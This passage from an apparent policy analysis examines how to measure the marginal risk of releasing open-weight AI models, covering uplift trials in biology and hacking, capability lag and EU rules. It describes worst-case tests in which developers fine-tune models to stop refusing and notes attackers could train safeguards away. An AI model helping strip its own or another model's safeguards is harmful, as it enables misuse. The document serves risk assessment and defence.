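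Someone also has to track total risk. Williams and colleagues think creep is especially plausible when no regulator or other body does. No developer can do it alone, because each one knows mainly about its own model. Errors in individual estimates would also accumulate, so a regulator should check the running total against actual fraud losses or cyberattacks where it can, though it would have almost no data on rare catastrophes.

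### Absolute thresholds beside marginal ones

The most practical remedy is to keep the marginal test and add a limit on absolute risk that doesn't rise when a competitor acts irresponsibly. Suppose society will tolerate a 5% chance that a novice succeeds at some attack. While the best available tools give a novice less than a 5% chance, a regulator can judge each release by how much risk it adds. Once the chance exceeds 5%, the developer has to show that its model adds essentially no risk, rather than just a little, and the government has to address the risk that already exists.

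This follows the usual order of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a process in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk and reduces it until it meets those criteria. A company that accepts more risk because a competitor has been careless is changing the criteria after seeing the result.

Few companies have set such criteria clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The best overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance makes any later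 weakening visible. Without one, outsiders have to infer the tolerance from the safeguards the company chooses.

Both leading companies with competitor clauses have taken steps towards absolute tests. Anthropic commits to analysing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and to acknowledging when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer can't make such an argument just by showing that a competitor is worse. But OpenAI's guidelines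 are early and concern training, and Anthropic commits to disclosing absolute risk, not to keeping it below a stated number.

For open-weight models, the limit needs a margin of safety. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests staying well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it, because people can remove safeguards and improve a model after release. It also suggests that developers may compare the upper end of an estimate's uncertainty range with the limit. If a trial puts a novice's chance of success at 4%, with a plausible range of 2% to 7%, the model would not yet pass a 5% limit. The developer would have to run a larger trial or reduce the danger. Using the upper end also helps against increases in risk that are too small for a single trial to detect, because the regulator no longer treats an uncertain result as zero.

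As with the cap, weights published abroad can push total risk over an absolute limit. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Without such an agreement, a government should at least have to strengthen its defences when the limit is exceeded, whether or not it can stop the next release.

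## How is a model measured against a baseline?

Caps, fixed dates and limits on absolute risk all depend on someone measuring what a model adds. An uplift trial does this by having people attempt a task with the model while a comparison group uses only the baseline tools. A capability comparison gives the new model and the baseline models the same tests. Both methods can show how much a model helps with a task, but a regulator also needs to know who would attempt the task and what would stop them.

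### The six steps of a full assessment

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how attackers would carry it out, and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a government agency would use the same model differently.
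2. Establish the existing risk, as it would be without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal (such as laws against distributing sexual images of children).
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add after allowing for the existing risk and defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk by adapting old defences or building new ones.
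6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will take them up.

The fourth step does the subtraction that defines marginal risk, but it depends on the second and third steps. An existing defence can still be inadequate. Police already investigate sexual images of children, for example, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated images may overwhelm the police.

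Two threats that look equally serious in the fourth step can differ in the fifth. For software vulnerabilities, the researchers found that defenders could use language models to extend their existing automated tools. For sexual imagery of non-consenting adults, they thought it was too late to control the general image models, many of which could run on a phone. Platforms could still remove versions tailored to produce such images.

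In February 2024 the researchers applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual imagery of non-consenting adults, and sexual imagery of children. Six were incomplete, so on their own they could not show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. The researchers thought this helped to explain why the debate was so contentious, since people who disagreed had often analysed different steps under different assumptions.

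Later work has filled part of the gap, mostly at the fourth step and in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the human trials from 2023 to 2026. The early trials were small. Neither a 2024 exercise with 15 teams nor a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts found a significant effect, and a 2025 Anthropic laboratory trial had only eight participants. A trial of two Claude models reported larger effects, with scores 2.53 times as high for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

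Two more substantial trials appeared in February 2026, and they gave very different results.

### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) switched off.

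For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) did so.

The trial had nine successes in total, too few to show whether the models had no effect, seriously hindered people, or more than doubled their success rate. The success rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate without one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, this range means that between about 1.6% and 17% would succeed with one.

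The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A cautious regulator who works from the upper end of that range would plan for models making success about 2.6 times as likely, even though the main result was "not significant".

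The baseline in this trial was the internet without AI, so the result measures the combined effect of the leading models of mid-2025. It can't show what one more open-weight release would add for someone who already has those models. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, stages where existing defences could stop an attacker.

### A trial at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems that they could solve at a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group again had the internet without AI. Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and over 17% among people with models.

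The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the percentage of right answers. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a probability of about 18%. The percentage of right answers therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect.

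*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two trials, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but the trials also differed in other ways. In the computer trial, only ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, and each person sometimes used models and sometimes did not.

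The most useful result for choosing a baseline comes from the one computer task where the models did not help, a long virology problem. The control group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the method they needed, and they think this is why the models did not help. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable. But if the explanation is right, adding a single document to the baseline removed the uplift.

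### A trial with no internet-only group

"Uplift" means little until the assessor says what the control group had access to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label for such studies because it doesn't specify the study design, the quantity researchers are estimating or the direction of the effect.

Unlike the two trials above, the one in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave its control group a rival model whose weights were already public, Kimi K3. Before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, the company gave ten novices access to Beam and ten access to Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, using only their assigned model, and an expert scored the plans.

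The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and concluded only that neither model materially helped novices.

The trial offers weak evidence that Beam, as the company had trained it, helped novices no more than a model they could already download. It had no internet-only group, so it could not measure how much either model helped, and a task on which 17 of 20 people score zero is a poor way to detect small differences. Beam's lower average may also partly reflect its refusals, which an attacker could try to train away. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%.

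### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

Trials with people are slow. Two of the companies released new models during the eight-week laboratory trial. Automated tests are much quicker, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes them as broad and reproducible, though they capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse. Most developers therefore rely heavily on comparing test scores.

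The most thorough published example for an open-weight release is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss. The researchers assumed that attackers would alter the model after downloading it, so they trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had expert skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

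They then compared the altered versions with existing models:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closed comparator | o3 with its refusals removed | Ordinary o3 |
| Open-weight comparators | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | None |
| Altered gpt-oss against o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests, behind on the other three | Level or behind on every test |
| Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models | Usually ahead, often by little | Not compared |

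The biology tests included finding errors in laboratory instructions and answering questions about practical know-how that rarely appears in textbooks. On a new test of troubleshooting, both the original and the altered gpt-oss did clearly better than the other open-weight models. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests, on which the altered gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

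When the researchers instead tested gpt-oss as released and without a browser, they found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near its level. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference. The model did well on the easiest hacking puzzles, but neither it nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Both models therefore lacked this ability in August 2025, but two scores of zero can't show which was closer to gaining it. We also can't infer from these scores what 2026 models such as Mythos can do.

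The cybersecurity tests did not compare gpt-oss with any other open-weight model. They support the claim that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than a commercially available closed model, but they don't show how much it added to what criminals could already do with downloadable models.

OpenAI had a second reason to compare gpt-oss with o3. The company had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A model that scored below o3 was therefore probably below High too, which is an argument about absolute risk. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so scoring below ChatGPT Agent would have made gpt-oss look safe by comparison without showing that it was below High.

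### Should the closed model keep its safeguards?

One of OpenAI's biology tests, which asks openly about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The models OpenAI offered to the public score about 0% because they always refuse, and human experts score about 20%. The altered gpt-oss scored higher than the experts, so it was more than 20 points ahead of the public models. But it scored lower than the baseline OpenAI used, a version of o3 without refusals.

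OpenAI used the version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what attackers could get from the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* instead lets assessors judge a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, while judging an open-weight model by the most attackers could get from its weights. An assessor who did this would usually find a larger added risk than one who used OpenAI's method.

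Reflection AI's baseline makes its top danger rating hard to reach. A model is rated "Critical" for cyberattacks only if it makes a decisive contribution that attackers could not have got from an already released open model or from a leading model without strong safeguards. If any single model of either kind can serve as the baseline, one badly guarded closed service could keep every equally capable open model out of the category.

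Some evidence suggests that safeguards in 2025 stopped few people. In the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, which seems to favour OpenAI's baseline. But many of the questions concerned laboratory knowledge that a legitimate researcher might also need, and OpenAI's researchers saw substantial refusals on only one of their four biology tests, which was openly malicious. The safeguards may be weak against innocent-looking questions and much stronger against openly malicious ones.

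It is sensible to test the closed model both with and without its safeguards. If the scores are close, it hardly matters which one is used as the baseline. OpenAI used the ordinary version of o3 for cybersecurity because it refused only 0.7% of the time. If the scores are far apart, as on the openly malicious biology test, the assessor also needs to find out what skilled testers can get from the guarded service in a fixed number of hours. An assessor who uses the unguarded score without that evidence is assuming that the safeguards do nothing.

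### Equal effort for every model

A comparison can also mislead if the assessor tries harder to raise one model's score than another's. Suppose a new model scores 50 as released and 60 after its developer trains it to score as high as possible. A rival that is already public would score 49 and 59 under the same conditions. Comparing the new model after this training with the rival as released would show a gap of 11 points, when the gap under equal conditions is 1.

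| | Rival as released (49) | Rival after extra training (59) |
|---|---|---|
| **New model as released (50)** | New model ahead by 1 | New model behind by 9 |
| **New model after extra training (60)** | New model ahead by 11 | New model ahead by 1 |

OpenAI's comparison falls in the bottom left cell. OpenAI gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, and its researchers acknowledged that they had therefore underestimated how dangerous those rivals could be made. This probably exaggerated the relative danger of gpt-oss, so it does not undermine the finding that the release added little risk. A developer that gave extra training only to the rival models could hide a real increase in risk.

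It is easier to test models under equal conditions when nobody alters them. Reflection AI gave Beam and 12 other open-weight models the same biology tests three times each, using each model's highest reasoning setting and the same limit on answer length. This was a fair comparison of the models as their developers had trained them. But a model can score lower in such a comparison because it refuses more often, and attackers can change an open-weight model's refusals more easily than any other part of it.

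A regulator should therefore ask for all the models to be compared both as released and after the same amount of extra training. The second comparison is expensive, and OpenAI's researchers said they could not afford to do it for every rival. If a regulator or a testing institute gave the leading public models this extra training once and published the scores, each developer would only have to pay for training its own model.

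### What happens to the weights after release

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in a journal in March 2026, identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release, and stated that there was no standard procedure for them. Most research on altering models concerns further training, and researchers know less about what attackers could do by merging models or removing parts of them.

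Even a thorough test before release can miss later improvements. In OpenAI's study, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. Better search tools, or software that lets a model check its own work, could raise the scores of models downloaded years earlier. OpenAI used fairly simple software around its models and acknowledged that more elaborate software might have improved their performance.

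However, later improvements do not always change the marginal risk. If a new technique raises every public model's score by ten points, the total danger may grow a lot, but the newest model's lead over the others stays the same. The technique changes the assessment of a release only if it helps that model more than the others. A regulator that limits absolute risk has to respond in either case.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends repeating the affected tests whenever a model's training, tools or release method changes materially. Once a model's weights are published, a new test can still show where defences need strengthening and correct the baseline for the next model.

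### Why a test score is not an estimate of harm

Kimi K3 scored 60% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, on which the median human expert scores less than 31%. Yet eight of the ten novices who used it in Reflection AI's trial scored zero. The test measured how well the model could answer precise questions written by experts, whereas the novices had to work out what to ask, recognise wrong answers and combine the answers they got.

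The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found similar problems. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. In the computer trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Test scores may therefore overstate what novices can do with a model now, but the gap may shrink as novices get better at using models.

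A test also leaves out some stages of an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of working out a correct method and a 5% chance of then carrying it out in a laboratory, for an overall chance of 1%. If a model raises the chance of working out the method to 60%, a knowledge test would show a gain of 40 percentage points, but the overall chance would rise only to 3%. To estimate the expected harm from that increase, a regulator would still need to know how many people would try and how much damage a successful attack would do.

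The number of attempts a model needs also matters, because the same ability could be dangerous in one kind of attack and nearly useless in another. OpenAI's researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker searching a copy of the software for flaws might be able to make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

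Small differences between scores may mean nothing. Beam came first on the pathogen test with 61%, but the top five models were within one percentage point of each other. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide. The researchers also noted that their scores did not measure other things that could make one model more dangerous than another, such as how often a model makes up facts and how easy it is to run or retrain.

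OpenAI's researchers said of their cybersecurity tests that a low score is strong evidence that a model lacks a skill it would need to be dangerous, though a high score does not prove that it is dangerous. A low score is strong evidence only if the testers made a serious effort to get the model to show the skill. A regulator could use cheap automated tests to clear models that still score badly after being retrained as an attacker might retrain them, and reserve slow, expensive trials with human participants for the rest.

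## How quickly does each baseline change?

A comparison with other models is valid only while attackers would still choose those models. A pre-AI baseline with a fixed date hardly changes, though ordinary search engines no longer fully match it because their results now include AI summaries. The other baselines can change with any major model release.

The usual measure of this change is capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates it from an index that combines many tests. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, though neither model had changed, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.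 The figure therefore depends on when it is measured.

The measured lag also depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose closed models pass 50% on some test in January and 60% in July, and in November the best open-weight score jumps from 45% to 60%. By Raschka's method, the lag is four months, from July to November. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, would also count the ten months during which only closed models could score 50%. The longer figure is more useful for planning defences because it shows how long only closed models had an ability.

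### Britain's study of hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The institute first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of the tasks, while 8 required an expert with more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

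The second test used simulated company networks. The one AISI describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

AISI's main finding is a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025. This narrowing is uncertain because the two ranges overlap, the newer one is based on only two models, and V4-Pro does not fit it well. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was released.

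The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and may succeed more often even if V4-Pro is no better at hacking. A lag in test scores can therefore understate how much attackers' options have improved.

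AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to raise their scores. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI warns that the results cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

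### What later tests found

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out within weeks of GLM-5.2, and AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it was never able to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did for 20 flaws on average.

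By December the open-weight models had largely made up that jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new Kimi model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three harder networks as a leading closed model from June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the models anyone could download had become better at hacking. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that a successful attack with the Kimi model cost about $42.

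Moonshot AI says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A measured lag can therefore be partly a developer's choice, and attackers may be able to shorten it by training the ability back in.

Estimates for other fields, and for AI ability in general, vary more. Some come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and publishes a general index of model ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate hacking index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) dates the model's abilities by the closed models it resembles. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

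| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Hacking, several tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| General ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | Best models | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
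| General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days | Raschka |

The choice of tests explains some of the spread. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its tests in advance and included some that were not public, so developers could not train models on those questions. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out, but in the review *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed six months and suspected that the model did better on benchmarks than in practice.

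A baseline limited to American models would also be more out of date. In early December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The trend differs across these fields. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell and then held steady. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that a single index can mislead. In June, its trend line for one index pointed to a lag of zero on December 3. Dborin was sceptical because the average over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka found a lag of three months on a related index.

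### How much ability a month represents

A lag in months does not show how much better the closed models are. CAISI estimates that difference with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))**

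CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of success. In its May 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

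A model that is "eight months behind" can therefore fail at much of what the best closed models do reliably, though the same lag would matter less if progress were slow. To judge what a release adds, a regulator should look at the difference in ability and use the lag to estimate when that difference will disappear.

### Models small enough for a home computer

The baseline of non-dual-use models also changes, because small models keep improving. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card could fit a model with up to about 40 billion parameters, stored at roughly half a byte each. The average lag ranged from about six months on one general index to twelve on a leaderboard where people vote for the answers they prefer.

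Some of the models in Epoch AI's data were far smaller than that. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 61% on graduate-level science questions and 74% on a broader test of knowledge. OpenAI's closed o1-mini had scored 60% and 74% eight months earlier. A 4-billion-parameter model from Tencent also scored 61% on the science questions but only 52% on the broader test, so a small model that matches an older one in one subject may be well behind it in others. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag somewhat longer.

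The pattern continued into 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters from February 2026, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 144.7 for Claude Opus 4.1 that August. The margins of error overlap, so the three are hard to tell apart. A model small enough to fit on the gaming card was therefore roughly six to ten months behind two leading closed models.

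These results make a category based on parameter count unstable. The size limit in the 2023 definition of "dual-use" does not separate weak models from strong ones, or models that run on home computers from those that need data centres. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model is too small under either reading of "tens of billions". Qwen 3.5 Flash is large enough under both, although someone could run a model of that size at home.

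The baseline set by exempt models also rises without anyone changing the rule. If the best exempt models stay about a year behind the frontier, a comparison with them can never show more than about a year of progress, however dangerous AI has become overall. In 2023 the exempt models could do little harm, but by 2026 the same definition included models that a regulator might have wanted to restrict three years earlier.

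General tests may exaggerate how soon dangerous skills reach small models. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a gaming graphics card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. If so, hacking ability like that of the closed models of February 2026 would reach home computers after roughly two years. This is only a forecast, and Osman founded a company in this field, but it is a reason not to assume that a small model that matches last year's models on exams also matches them at hacking.

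### Closed models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags start from the date a closed model became available for testing. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and CAISI's comparison of general ability covers only publicly released models. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but no score for it.

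Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to selected security firms in April and sells it to the public in June, and an open-weight model matches it in November. The lag is ten, seven or five months, depending on the starting date. A regulator measuring what attackers can already use should exclude the private model until June, unless someone steals it or the selected firms misuse it. But a regulator who wants early warning needs to know about the model in January. A public baseline would not yet include it, so the regulator would need confidential reports from companies.

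### How soon a comparison expires

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026. Moonshot AI promised the weights of Kimi K3 by July 27, less than six weeks later. If another developer had wanted to publish a model that reached step 15 of "The Last Ones", an assessor using released weights as the baseline would have found an improvement of four steps in early July and none in August, even though the model under review had not changed. A trial with human volunteers that began in June could have finished after its baseline was obsolete.

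An outdated comparison with released weights tends to overstate what the next release adds, because people keep the old weights and gain new ones. A finding based on closed models can become either too strict or too lenient. A provider can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw a model, as happened with Anthropic's in June 2026, and an open-weight release that seemed to add little risk may then add a great deal.

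### Two readings of a short lag

Some people take a short lag as evidence that openness adds little risk, since closed models could already do the same things. Others take it as a warning that defenders have little time. The two groups make different assumptions about whether closed models' safeguards work.

An open release helps fewer extra attackers when the closed service's safeguards are weaker. This holds whether the open-weight model arrives two or eleven months after the closed one, because the lag determines only when the extra attackers get the ability.

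The tests of Kimi K3 can support either side of the argument over whether publishing its weights added much risk. Four publicly released closed models had already completed "The Last Ones", so the ability was not new. But AISI and CAISI had tested the American models without some of the safeguards that are switched on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Without evidence of how well the American safeguards stop real attackers, the lag alone cannot show that the added risk was small.

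A short interval between open-weight releases is a stronger argument against blocking one particular model than against a rule that binds every developer. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers would have waited only about six weeks for Kimi K3. Withholding both models would have delayed them longer.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same ability. If a hospital needs eight months to replace its vulnerable systems, a five-month lag leaves it exposed for three months. It would be exposed for longer if it had no access to the closed model or didn't hear about the danger right away.

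Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations with skilled security staff, such as Hugging Face. Where defenders are slow, a lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models is a reason to start helping them when the closed model appears.

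## How do existing rules write a baseline into their text?

The European Union, California and New York have all written comparisons into their AI rules. The US government did the same in a 2025 export rule that it later abandoned. The baselines include the best models in the world, a developer's own older products and library books. The comparisons determine which models carry duties, how heavy those duties are and which harms count. None of the rules now in force uses added risk to decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights.

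### The EU's definition moves with the frontier

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act's baseline is therefore the most advanced models, whether open or closed.

The EU definition reverses the usual effect of comparing a model with existing ones. A model that only equals what attackers can already use passes a marginal-risk test because it adds no risk, but a model that equals the best existing models enters the EU's strictest category. That makes sense for a definition that selects models for closer examination.

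The threshold also rises as the most advanced models improve. Suppose the best models score 100 on some scale of dangerous ability when the law takes effect, and 200 two years later. A new model that scores 120 is then more dangerous than any the definition first covered, but it doesn't match the most advanced. The definition doesn't depend on whether society has improved its defences in the meantime.

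Open-weight models are the most likely to fall outside such a rule for this reason, since they are usually less capable than closed ones. The US testing centre CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. A developer in that position could argue that its model does not match the most advanced models, however useful it might be to an attacker.

The act's computing threshold, by contrast, is a fixed number, so more models cross it as training runs grow. The EU's code of practice for these models includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In an accompanying statement, the independent experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Their suggested remedies included raising the threshold,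 giving developers a faster way to contest it, and enforcing the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

That advice would spare the developers of many harmless models paperwork. But if regulators enforced the rules only at the frontier, a developer's duties for a dangerous open-weight model could end once other models overtook it, even though people were still using their copies. Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but a model above a fixed threshold stays above it however capable other models become.

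### Safe reference models in the EU code

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) in July 2025. Developers can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The code's main test is absolute. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable levels of capability, explains what risk it considers acceptable and adds a safety margin. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. The test still depends on a baseline, however, because the code describes the risks of weapons and cyberattacks partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. It does not specify whether to measure from the barriers of 2023 or from those that existing AI models have already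 lowered.

An explicit baseline appears in a shortcut for models that are no more dangerous than an earlier one, which the code calls a safe reference model. A model can be the reference for a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

- **History:** It was on the market before the code's publication, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.
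- **Visibility:** The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into characteristics such as the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- **No contrary evidence:** There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

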